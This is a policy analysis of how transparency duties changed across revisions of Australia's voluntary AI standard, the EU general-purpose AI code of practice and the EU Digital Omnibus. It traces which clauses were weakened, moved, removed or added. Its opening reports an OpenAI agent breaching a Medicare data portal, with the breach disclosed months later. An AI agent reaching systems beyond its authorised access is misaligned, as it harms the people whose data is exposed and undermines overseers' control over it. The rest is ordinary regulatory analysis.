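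The government expanded its plans in November, after learning that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. OpenAI did not tell the government about the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the proposals also include ongoing disclosures about developers' safety and security frameworks.

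These plans apply mainly to the developers of the most advanced models, and most of the information would go to the government. They don't revive the guardrails proposed in 2024, which would also have covered the organizations that use high-risk systems and are closer to the people those systems affect.

Privacy law will fill part of that gap. From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that the duty applies even if a human reviews the output. This obligation is binding and public, unlike the voluntary standard. But it covers only decisions, and a line in a privacy policy is less useful to a rejected applicant than a notice about her own case.

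### The public and the people affected

Merging clauses tends to remove details but keep the subjects. The crosswalk maps nine of the twelve clauses on informing users to two new ones, and four clauses on records to one. When drafters combine clauses in this way, they have to choose one verb, one set of recipients and one list of contents, and they leave out whatever doesn't fit.

Guardrail 1 called on organizations to "establish, implement and publish an accountability process", including a strategy for complying with regulation. The new practice is called "Decide who is accountable", and the word "publish" has gone. Clause 1.4.1 now has organizations "document and communicate" their strategy, their policies and how they will comply with the law. It doesn't name an audience, so an email to staff would satisfy it. (Federal agencies publish transparency statements under a separate policy.)

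This loss is smaller than it looks. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, guardrail 1 has 21 clauses, and none of them mentions publication. A company could follow every clause without publishing anything, and one that tried to follow the title's call to publish had to guess which parts to release. The new clause goes slightly further by requiring organizations to communicate their strategic intent, which they previously had only to "create and document". Still, outsiders could cite the old title when asking a company to publish, and no clause replaces it.

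The change to guardrail 6, on informing users, matters more in practice. The old clause 6.1.2 had organizations adopt a "requirement to disclose the use of AI to impacted parties", whether those parties used the system directly or were the subject of a decision. The new clause 4.2.1 calls for a policy on "when and how they will be informed". An organization can meet the new clause by having a policy, whereas the old clause also specified that the policy must be to disclose. The introduction to the new practice still includes the expectation that people should know when AI decisions affect them.

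A changed definition narrows the clause further. The clause covers "AI users" and "affected stakeholders that engage directly" with AI systems, decisions or content. The 2024 definition of an AI user included individuals, but the new glossary equates the term largely with organizations that deploy AI. The clause therefore covers individuals only if they are stakeholders who engage directly, and a job applicant who was ranked by software and then rejected by a manager may not have engaged directly with any of these. The exclusion was probably unintended, because the glossary has a separate term, "AI end user", that includes individuals. But a company could still cite the wording to avoid telling applicants anything.

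The same clause also improves transparency, because organizations should now tell users and affected people about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential risks. The old standard had them document capabilities and limitations but did not clearly require them to share that information.

Rules on AI-generated content moved to another document. The old clause 6.2.5 covered labeling and watermarking where stakeholders expected them, and had deployers require the same of their suppliers. One sentence replaced it, referring to separate guidance that was still "forthcoming" in October 2025. The 2026 web text links to the finished guidance.

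Guardrail 7, on challenging AI decisions, is largely unchanged. People can still raise concerns and receive responses, and organizations must now communicate, as well as document, how they review complaints. A new clause lets people "understand, challenge and appeal" decisions at the appropriate time, though the centre marks it as particularly relevant to developers. The old process was also supposed to let affected people understand "how and for what purpose" an organization was using AI. The new text drops this and instead makes purpose a field in the organization's own register.

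### Suppliers and auditors

Guardrail 8 covered the information developers and deployers give each other. Developers were to supply as much as possible about a system's technical details, tests, risks and data while protecting commercial secrets. The new clause 4.3.2 keeps nearly all of that list and adds the findings of external audits.

Deployers are now asked to share less information with their suppliers. The old clause 8.1.2 stated that deployers "are required to share" the expected use of the system, any unexpected bias, and faults or incidents. Its successor, clause 4.3.3, has them share "as much of the following information as possible", and the list no longer includes expected use.

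A developer needs to know how a system will be used to give relevant warnings. If a hospital plans to sort patients with a model that its developer tested for office work, the developer can point out the mismatch only if the hospital reveals its plan. The 2024 standard had developers describe the risks "related to the deployers use of the system", while the new guidance has them describe known risks in general. The 2024 standard also had boxes on procurement that advised deployers to work out the expected use with their suppliers. The new guidance has no such boxes, although the centre reports that businesses had wanted more advice on procurement.

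Guardrail 9 called for organizations to keep records "to allow third parties to assess compliance with guardrails". The new clause 4.1.1 calls for a register of AI models and systems "with sufficient detail to inform key stakeholders and support future conformance assessments". It no longer mentions third parties, and an organization may decide who its key stakeholders are.

But the purpose of assessment remains, and some of the wording that looks new is old. Clause 9.2.7 already had organizations document their systems in enough detail to inform the people responsible and "any third-party stakeholders". A separate new clause has them record tests "to support external audits and oversight". The bigger loss came from a change outside the text. In 2024, the "future conformance assessments" were expected to be those in the proposed mandatory guardrails, but since December 2025 it has been unclear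 what the phrase refers to. Neither version gives outsiders the right to see the register.

### What the new guidance added

The register became more useful. It still has eleven fields, but "origin, fine-tuning and updates where applicable" replaced "technical specifications". Many businesses use a model that another company trained and may later alter, and the old register had no field for such changes. With the new register, an auditor can ask which model was running on the day of a disputed decision. A related clause covers how developers tell their customers about changes to a model.

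Developers gained most of the new duties, as the department had promised in 2024. They should test a system's capabilities and limitations and "clearly communicate results to deployers prior to deployment", with no exception for commercial secrets. Developers of general-purpose systems should also share their training data sources and model cards, which are standardized descriptions of a model and its test results, with recipients including researchers and regulators. The old supply-chain clauses mentioned neither group. However, developers are asked to share this information only as far as possible, so they can still withhold some of it on commercial grounds.

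Under another new clause, 3.4.1, organizations report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, "to relevant regulators and/or the public in a reasonable timeframe". The 2024 standard covered reports to suppliers and reports that other laws already required, but had no general clause like this. The "and/or" lets an organization tell a regulator without telling the public. The public still gains more from the clause than it lost with the removal of the word "publish", because the clause specifies an event, a recipient and roughly when to report.

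Organizations should also set up a process to inform employees, customers and business partners when they retire a system. Because all of this remains voluntary, the added and lost provisions will not necessarily change how much anyone learns.

### Two tiers

As written, the 2024 standard was all or nothing: "To completely adopt the standard, your organisation will need to adopt all 10 guardrails." In *Foundations*, the National AI Centre instead tells organizations they needn't implement everything at once. It sorts the 30 items into 13 under "Getting started" and 17 under "Next steps".

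| Subject | Getting started | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Keep a register; disclose the use of AI | Explain capabilities and limitations; share information along the supply chain; explain outcomes |
| Complaints | Set up channels to question or challenge decisions | Look for patterns in feedback |
| Incidents | – | Investigate, document and analyze them |

Someone dealing with a business at the first stage should therefore learn that it uses AI and have a way to complain, but may not get an explanation of the outcome. Without one, complaining is harder because they won't know what to dispute. The next steps have no deadline. An organization takes them as its use of AI grows or its governance matures, and it decides for itself when either has happened.

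The tiers sensibly put disclosure and complaints first. A small business that does these two things helps its customers more than one that gives up on 116 clauses. The risk is that few organizations will move beyond "Getting started". *Foundations* also leaves out the best of the new disclosure duties, which is to report incidents to regulators or the public. Its item on incidents covers only investigation and learning.

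### Does the crosswalk work?

"All practices have now been integrated into the Implementation practices," the National AI Centre wrote, and it referred users of the old standard to the crosswalk table. *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a client guide from the law firm Allens, repeated the claim and directed clients to the same table. The crosswalk was originally a separate web page, and the centre has since appended it to the edition on the new website.

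That appended version has a row for each of the 116 old clauses, but seven rows refer to sections that don't exist. In both the October 2025 text and the 2026 web text, practice 2 ends at section 2.3, practice 3 at 3.4 and practice 4 at 4.4.

| Old clause | Subject | Crosswalk's destination | Closest published clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1.5, 6.2.6 | Reporting under the Online Safety Act | 3.5.2 | 3.4.2 |
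| 6.2.5 | Labeling AI-generated content | 4.6.1–4 | 4.4.1 |
| 7.1.5 | Reviewing complaints | 2.4.2 | 2.3.2 |
| 8.1.1 | What developers tell deployers | 4.5.2 | 4.3.2 |
| 8.1.2 | What deployers tell suppliers | 4.5.4 | 4.3.3 |
| 9.2.4 | Technical details from suppliers | 4.5.1 | 4.3.1 |

All seven belong to guardrails 6 to 9, which deal with disclosure, complaints and records. Other rows point to existing clauses on the wrong subject. The crosswalk maps the old clauses on staff training to 1.2.1, which covers accountability in the supply chain, and the old clause on supply-chain responsibilities to 1.3.1, which covers training. Two more rows, including one for a clause on keeping "auditable monitoring logs", refer to an introductory section on "Documentation and record keeping", but the new guidance has no section with that title.

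Someone probably prepared the crosswalk from an earlier draft and didn't update it when the sections changed. Its references to 4.5.1 and 4.5.2 fit this explanation, since they correspond to the published 4.3.1 and 4.3.2. Revisions have since made at least one correct row wrong. In October 2025, the clause on putting information duties into contracts was at 4.3.4, as the crosswalk indicates. In the National AI Centre's web text, it is now the last bullet under 4.3.3, in a list of things for deployers to share with developers, where it makes no grammatical sense.

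*Foundations* does have items numbered 3.5 and 4.5, but its 4.5 is about explaining outcomes to the people affected, not about suppliers. A reader who looked up the number there would compare unrelated duties.

Each of the seven clauses has a recognizable successor, so the wrong numbers in the crosswalk don't by themselves show that a duty is missing. But because of these errors, readers can't use the crosswalk to confirm the centre's claim and have to search the full text. A reader who looks there for the successor to the old clause 8.1.2 will find it at 4.3.3 and notice that it omits expected use, but can't tell whether the crosswalk's "4.5.4" included it.

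The crosswalk shows where each clause went but not whether it changed, and it has no rows for the guardrails' titles, so it would not have revealed the loss of "publish" even with correct numbers. The centre's claim holds if a "practice" means a subject, but not if it means everything the old clauses set out for organizations to do.

### Kept, weakened, moved, removed and added

The judgments below compare the 2024 standard with the long version of October 2025. The categories are close to Zhu's, with "kept" replacing "retained" and "moved" replacing "relocated". The record-keeping row is a close call because the new text still mentions future assessments. The "publish" row is also a close call because no clause ever put it into effect.

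| Obligation | Judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put information duties into supplier contracts | Kept | Nearly identical wording |
| Developers inform deployers about systems | Kept | Almost the same list, with audit findings added |
| Tell affected people about the use of AI | Weakened | A requirement to disclose became a policy on when and how to inform |
| Explain the purpose of AI use to affected people | Weakened | Purpose is now only a field in the register |
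| Report faults and bias to suppliers | Weakened | "Required to share" became "as much … as possible" |
| Keep records for third parties to assess | Weakened | "Key stakeholders" replaced third parties |
| Label AI-generated content | Moved | The clause refers to separate guidance |
| Publish the accountability process | Removed | "Communicate" has no stated audience |
| Tell suppliers the expected use | Removed | Missing from the new list |
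| Record a model's origin and updates | Added | New field in the register |
| Report serious incidents to regulators or the public | Added | No general clause in 2024 |
| Share model cards with researchers and regulators | Added | New recipients, for general-purpose systems only |
| Announce the retirement of a system | Added | No earlier equivalent |

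## From required to optional: the drafts of the EU code for general-purpose AI

Both versions of Australia's guidance were voluntary, so none of the dropped clauses had ever been a legal duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but it sets out how companies can comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Readers can therefore compare each draft with the law as well as with the previous draft. Three drafts and a final text appeared within eight months. In that time, several promises to inform the public, none of which the Act required, became optional or conditional.

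### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes most of the relevant provisions. Article 53 requires providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, to document how they trained and tested each model and to give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. They must also give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

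Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The two articles require providers to publish only the training summary, not their test results or safety frameworks.

The AI Office selected thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. They published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and on March 11, 2025. The final text followed on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies have to show compliance in some other way.

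### "Encouraged" and "commit to"

The third draft drew the sharpest objections. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, wrote that providers would now have to disclose only "contact details", while any meaningful information about data, models and governance was optional. It also objected to weaker copyright provisions and to the treatment of risks to fundamental rights. WITNESS, a human rights organization focused on video and AI-generated media, wrote that the draft had "heavily eroded transparency provisions" and gave companies too much room to avoid outside assessment.

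CAIDP proposed replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". On the four-level ladder that Zhu used for company frameworks, "commit to" is at the top and "encourage" is at the bottom. The AI Office can hold a signatory to a commitment but not to an encouragement. Changing "commit to" to "are encouraged" therefore makes a duty optional, and a hurried reader could miss the change because the text still covers the same subject. The final text mostly uses "will" instead of "commit to" in its detailed measures, but both are at the top of the ladder.

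| Matter | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the model | "Commit to drawing up and providing" listed items | "Commit to" completing a standard form | "Will" document everything in the form |
| Publishing that documentation | "Encouraged to consider" it | Same, but "commit to" publishing contact details | Same as third draft, with "will" |
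| Publishing a summary of the copyright policy | "Commit to" | "Encouraged to" | "Encouraged to" |
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | "Commit to" publishing both, or similar documents | "Commit to" publishing relevant information "where necessary" | "Will" publish summaries of both, where necessary |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Commit to" it for some risks | "Commit to" it unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | "Will" arrange it, with two exceptions |
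| Outside evaluation after release | "Commit to ensuring" it | "Commit to facilitating" it | "Will provide" free access, with one exception |

### Documentation for regulators and customers

The second draft listed what a provider would document. For regulators, this included the names of the web crawlers that collected training data, the organizations that managed data annotators, and the number and location of those annotators. It also included the owner and location of the computers, their energy sources and the resulting emissions.

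The transparency group, led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, replaced the list with a form. The version in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) has no fields for any of these items. A company still describes in general terms how it obtained and annotated its data, and it reports the energy used in training. But without the location or the energy sources, the AI Office can't work out the emissions from that figure. The copyright section still covers the crawlers. The other details would have gone only to regulators, and the code no longer has companies report them to anyone.

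The second draft listed "all tests and test results" for every model, but the form in the third draft included a field for evaluation results only among the extra items for models with systemic risk. Article 53 requires every provider that isn't exempt to document "the results of its evaluation", so the form covered less than the law it was meant to explain. Because a voluntary code can't waive a statutory duty, a company that relied on the form alone could have omitted results the law required it to document.

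Customers also receive less detail. Under the second draft, downstream providers would have learned a model's exact number of parameters (its adjustable values), which is a rough measure of its size. Under the final form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), only the AI Office receives the exact number. Downstream providers and national authorities learn only its range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

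Other changes made the duties firmer. The third draft had providers supply information "in a timely manner", while the final text requires them to answer a customer's request for additional information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The recommended length for describing the training process doubled from 200 words to 400. The third draft also introduced a rule requiring providers to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model leaves the market. The final text, however, counts the ten years from the model's arrival on the market, so a company that sells a model for three years can discard the records three years sooner.

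### What companies publish

CAIDP was right that publishing the model documentation was optional, but wrong to treat this as a change. The second draft, the third draft and the final text all contain the same sentence, in which signatories "are encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose the documentation to the public. A company can follow this fully by considering disclosure and deciding against it. The third draft added the contact details so that customers and the AI Office would know where to send requests. The public lost no access to the documentation between December and March, and the Act had never entitled it to any.

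CAIDP's complaint about copyright was better founded. In the second draft, signatories would "commit to making publicly available" a summary of their copyright policy. They would also publish the names of all their crawlers and explain how website owners could block them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* only encourages signatories to publish the summary, and has them give the crawler information to "affected rightsholders", for example by publishing it. The final text restored the duty to publish the crawler information but left publishing the summary optional. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought the lower requirement made sense because the Act doesn't oblige providers to publish their copyright policies.

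The drafters explained the copyright changes much as Australia's National AI Centre explained its merger. In a note at the start of the section, they described the text as simpler and clearer and included a short crosswalk showing that old measures 2.1 and 2.2 had become measure I.2.1, but they did not mention that the merged measure made publication optional. By Zhu's rule, that change was only partly announced.

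For the most capable models, the important documents are the safety framework and the model report, in which a company sets out its tests, the risks it found and its reasons for releasing the model. The second draft had signatories publish both "at a minimum", with redactions, though they could publish similar documents such as model cards instead. It also suggested publishing the framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and the report within five days of the model's release. The drafters presented these deadlines as potential performance indicators and invited comments.

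The third draft removed all the performance indicators, including their deadlines. Its commitment on public transparency no longer named either document. Signatories would publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". The final text partly reverses this by naming the documents again, but signatories need only publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company makes the initial judgment of what is necessary and could conclude that it need not publish anything.

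Meanwhile, the code expanded what companies report to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The second draft already called for the results of the risk assessment, but its measures on model reports included none of these specifics.

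The code no longer includes the details about annotators and computers, but companies still have to write full frameworks and model reports. They send these to the AI Office, which, unlike the public, can order a company to withdraw a model. But the Act's confidentiality rules bind the Office, and outside researchers who see only a summary can't check whether it overlooked something. A business choosing between two models can't compare the full reports either.

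### Outside evaluation

WITNESS objected that the third draft let companies avoid outside assessment by pointing to their own expertise or to a "similarly safe" model. The second draft already had similar exemptions. It required a company to use outside assessors before release unless it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model posed no more risk than those already on the market. The third draft's commitment was arguably firmer because it required outside assessment unless the model was sufficiently safe, but the detailed measure contained the exemptions that WITNESS criticized.

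The final text allows two exceptions, one for models that are similarly safe to an existing one and one for companies that searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In-house expertise no longer exempts a company. The critics got much of what they wanted on this point, but not the universal requirement WITNESS had argued for.

The rules for testing after release became more specific. Signatories will give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They needn't provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe. They will publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and will not retaliate against those who follow the rules. A company can delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, except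 where disclosure would be unusually dangerous. The second draft had suggested a 60-day notification period and access for evaluators within 30 days of a request. The final measure sets no deadline for granting access.

OpenAI had weakened the promise of outside access in its own framework, and this measure partly makes up for that. OpenAI later signed the EU code, so a researcher it denies access can again cite a written commitment, at least for models on the EU market.

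### Risks that companies need not report

Both organizations objected most strongly to the treatment of fundamental rights. That treatment affects disclosure indirectly, because a company has nothing to report about a risk it doesn't assess. Under the second draft, every signatory would assess a fixed list of risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider.

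The final text restored part of this by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, and to describe in their reports how they did so. But discrimination did not return to the fixed list of four subjects: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Office can therefore expect results on cyberattacks from every signatory with such a model, but results on discrimination only from those that identified it as a systemic risk.

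WITNESS also asked for rules that would let people trace AI-generated content back to the model that made it. It acknowledged that neither the Act nor the code explicitly required this of general-purpose models, so the third draft had not removed any such requirement.

### Why the drafters gave way

The second draft explained most of its changes to the safety commitments in boxes below the text, which recorded companies' comments. Providers argued that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. They warned that mandatory outside assessment could become a system of prior approval, and that there were still few qualified assessors. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing.

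The first draft required the report a company sent to the AI Office to match the one it used for internal decisions. Companies objected that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters removed the rule. The concern is plausible, since people write less frankly when they know a regulator will read the result. But the AI Office lost a way to check that a company was telling it the same thing it told its own managers.

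Trade secrets and security explain the redactions better than they explain the optional wording. The second draft already let companies withhold sensitive commercial information and details that would help someone defeat a safeguard. Its copyright measure had a similar exception for business secrets. A company could therefore have protected its secrets and still published the rest.

The argument from legal basis is stronger. A code that helps companies comply with a law should not quietly add duties that the legislature left out, and companies might have refused to sign one that did. This argument probably also explains the phrase "where necessary", which ties publication to Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate risks. But the drafters applied it inconsistently. Article 55 doesn't mention free access for independent evaluators either, yet the code requires it as a way of finding risks.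 In the second draft, the drafters had justified publication on the same grounds, as a way to help outside researchers understand and reduce risks while the science was young. The Act's text allowed them to require publication or to leave it optional.

ODI, a data policy nonprofit that commented on three rounds of drafting, has another explanation, which is that the last round concentrated on discussions with the companies that provide the models. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that campaigners accused the Commission of yielding to large technology companies, while the companies still found the third draft too restrictive.

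### The public summary of training data

The training summary is a test case for the argument from legal basis, because the Act itself requires providers to publish it. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This applies to every provider, including those that refused to sign the code and those that release open-source models.

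The AI Office published the template in July 2025. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) is a critical account of it by Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version with the Mozilla Foundation. The official template covers all stages of training and adopts the think tank's categories of data sources. But companies give the size of their datasets in broad ranges, disclose little about licensed data and describe their data processing only in general terms. A company could write that it used state-of-the-art filters for illegal content without explaining what they removed.

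For data taken from the web, providers list the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of content they collected. Open Future had proposed the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains, with a separate list for each type of content. The official share is larger, but the template asks for a selection "in a representative manner across all modalities", which could mean a single list. If a company trains on text, images and video and ranks every site together, one type of content may fill most of the list. Open Future expects it to be text, though a ranking by file size could favor video, since video files are larger. Either way, a photographer whose images came from a smaller site couldn't learn from the summary that they had been collected.

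Open Future calls the template "watered down", measuring it against its own proposal, which never had legal force. The template still gives the public more than it had before August 2025, when the Act did not yet require any summary. It matters more whether broad ranges and general descriptions amount to the "sufficiently detailed" summary that the Act requires, and nobody can judge that without reading what companies submit.

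The start date also depends on the model's age. Providers have to publish a summary at once for models released since August 2, 2025, but have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Open Future worried that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to stay within the grace period. Even if they don't, some of the older models will probably have few users left by the time their summaries appear.

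### Since enforcement began

The AI Office couldn't enforce any of these duties in their first year. Its powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. An earlier copy of the page had 28 names. Eight have since disappeared and one has been added, with no explanation on the page. None of the eight is a major developer, so the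 change barely affects what the code covers.

The code has not changed since July 2025. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently. The taskforce could determine in practice how often publication is "necessary" without amending the code.

Some companies have published more than the code requires. ODI reports that soon after the code appeared, organizations including Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, published documentation in the EU's format. But the Commission's page doesn't show what each signatory has published, and companies give the AI Office their full documentation only when it asks. An outsider who can't find a document therefore can't tell whether the company failed to write it, the AI Office never requested it, or the office has it and must keep it confidential.

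xAI's framework, whose June 2026 revision came without any public account that Zhu could find, shows how this works. As a signatory to the safety chapter, xAI should have sent the AI Office a changelog, so the regulator may have an explanation that the public has never seen.

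## Exemptions, shorter forms and postponement in AI law

The drafters of the EU's code could loosen promises that went beyond the AI Act, but only the EU's legislators could change the Act itself. They did so in the summer of 2026, before most of the rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is part of a series of simplification packages, another of which cut sustainability reporting. It exempts some products from parts of the Act, shortens a public form and postpones the high-risk rules by a year or more. It also adds a few disclosure duties.

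The shortened form is the entry a company makes in the EU's database when it decides that its system is not high-risk. This entry has a longer history of revision than most parts of the Act, and the Commission tried to abolish it.

### How a company exempts its own system

An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Its provider must test and document it, give deployers instructions for using it, and register it in the database, most of which is public. Under Article 6(3), however, the provider can conclude that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it does one of four things:

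- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or swaying a person's judgment unless someone properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people can never qualify. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their job performance.

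Nobody has to approve a provider's conclusion that its system is exempt. The provider writes down its assessment before selling the system and shows it to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the system. An authority can only request assessments of systems it knows about, and the register lists those whose providers claim the exemption, so the authority can look into the doubtful ones. Employers can check the register before buying a tool, and journalists and trade unions can search it for claims that seem wrong.

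### From full registration to a shorter form

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no such exemption. Every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, and its provider had to register it. During negotiations, national governments wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament was willing to let providers claim an exemption if they first notified a regulator, which would have had three months to object. The final Act of 2024 allowed the exemption without this notification, but required providers to document their reasoning and register. Registration was therefore already the lighter alternative to having a regulator review each claim.

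In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting the registration requirement. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* and the draft recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) called registration a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers would still have documented their assessments for the authorities. This argument assumes that the provider is right about the system posing no significant risk, when registration is meant to let other people check that conclusion.

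In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), Europe's data protection authorities objected to deleting the registration requirement. The EDPB brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They argued that registration lets the public learn a provider's grounds for claiming the exemption, helps deployers examine a tool before they use it, and alerts authorities before the tool reaches the market. They added that people already interpreted the exemption differently, so some providers would get it wrong. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that deletion would tempt providers to claim exemptions unduly "to avoid public scrutiny".

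The European Commission estimated that deleting the duty would have saved at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year. The EDPB and EDPS quote this estimate. It is a tiny part of the €297 million to €433 million that the Commission expected the whole proposal to save.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both restored registration, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal in early May. Members of Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on June 29. The Commission had called registration disproportionate in its draft, but legislators described it in the final recital as "crucial for effective market surveillance and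 public accountability". They did, however, remove two of the nine fields on the registration form.

| Field | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Names and contact details of the provider and anyone acting for it | Kept |
| 4 | The system's trade name and other identifying references | Kept |
| 5 | Its intended purpose | Kept |
| 6 | The condition or conditions that the provider relies on | Kept |
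| 7 | A short summary of why the system is not high-risk | Dropped |
| 8 | Whether the system is on sale, withdrawn or recalled | Kept |
| 9 | The EU countries where it is available | Dropped |

Field 7 contained the grounds that the data protection authorities had wanted the public to see. They won the argument over whether companies should register, but the entry lost the field that their first reason depended on. The grounds are still in the provider's documentation, which only authorities can demand. Losing field 9 affects the authorities too. An official in Portugal, for example, can no longer tell from an entry whether the system is on sale there and has to ask the provider.

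The official explanations disclosed that the form was getting shorter, but not which fields were being removed. The recital describes the change as "streamlining the content", and Parliament's summary uses almost the same words. In the operative text, two numbered points "are deleted" without description, so a reader needs the old annex to identify them. SpringLex, an unofficial online copy of the 2024 text, still has both fields. By the test that Zhu applied to company frameworks, the legislators only partly announced this change. Readers can now trace the changes more easily than they could for Colorado's new act, because Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a redline of the whole Act.

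The revision also left an outdated reference in the Act. Providers of systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control register in a restricted section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. *Article 49, EU AI Act* lists the fields they fill in for an exempt system. The list omits both the condition and the summary of grounds, so even those authorities would not have learned them from the database. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 49, so the list still includes field 9, which no longer exists.

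### What a rejected applicant could look up

Suppose a company sells a tool that checks CVs for nursing jobs for a valid license and moves any CV without one to a separate folder. The company decides that this is a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt. A nurse who trained abroad writes her license number in an unfamiliar format, the tool misses it, and no recruiter ever opens the folder. Someone could well argue that the tool is filtering applicants, which is a listed high-risk use, but they would first have to know what the company had claimed.

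Under the 2021 proposal, the company could not have claimed an exemption. The nurse could have looked up the tool's maker, its purpose and the countries where it was on sale, and read its instructions for use and a declaration that it met the Act's requirements.

Under the 2024 Act, she could have seen less about the tool but more about the exemption, because the entry would have named the condition, "narrow procedural task", and summarized the company's reasons. If the summary had said that recruiters look at every application, including those in the separate folder, she could have told the regulator that nobody had looked at hers.

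Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, she would have found nothing. Under the law as adopted, she can find the tool's name, maker, purpose and status, and the condition the company relies on, which is that the task is narrow and procedural. She can't find out why the company thinks so, or whether the tool is on sale in her country.

The loss may be modest, because companies would have written the summaries themselves and many might only have repeated the wording of the condition. But even a vague summary is a public statement that a company may later have to defend. Filling in the two fields would also cost very little, less than €100 if that is the cost of a whole entry.

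The nurse's larger obstacle is that she may never learn the tool's name. The Act requires a deployer to inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but this doesn't apply to an exempt system. Private employers don't register the tools they use. She may get some information under data protection law, which gives people rights over their personal data and some automated decisions. The people most likely to use the database are therefore regulators, researchers and employers choosing a tool.

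### Later dates

The database entries will also arrive later, because in practice companies will have nothing to register before December 2027. The legislators did not postpone the part of the Act that covers registration, but registration depends on the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and those do not apply until then.

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
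|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready; December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision; August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
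| Template for plans to monitor systems after sale | February 2, 2026, compulsory | No compulsory template | September 2, 2027, voluntary |

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once companies had the means to comply. The German AI Association (2026) broadly welcomed the Omnibus as a "necessary corrective" but complained that companies could not plan around a movable date. The data protection authorities also questioned whether such a date would undermine legal certainty. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, using the latest ones the Commission had proposed. This lets companies plan, but it removes the chance that the rules would protect the public sooner.

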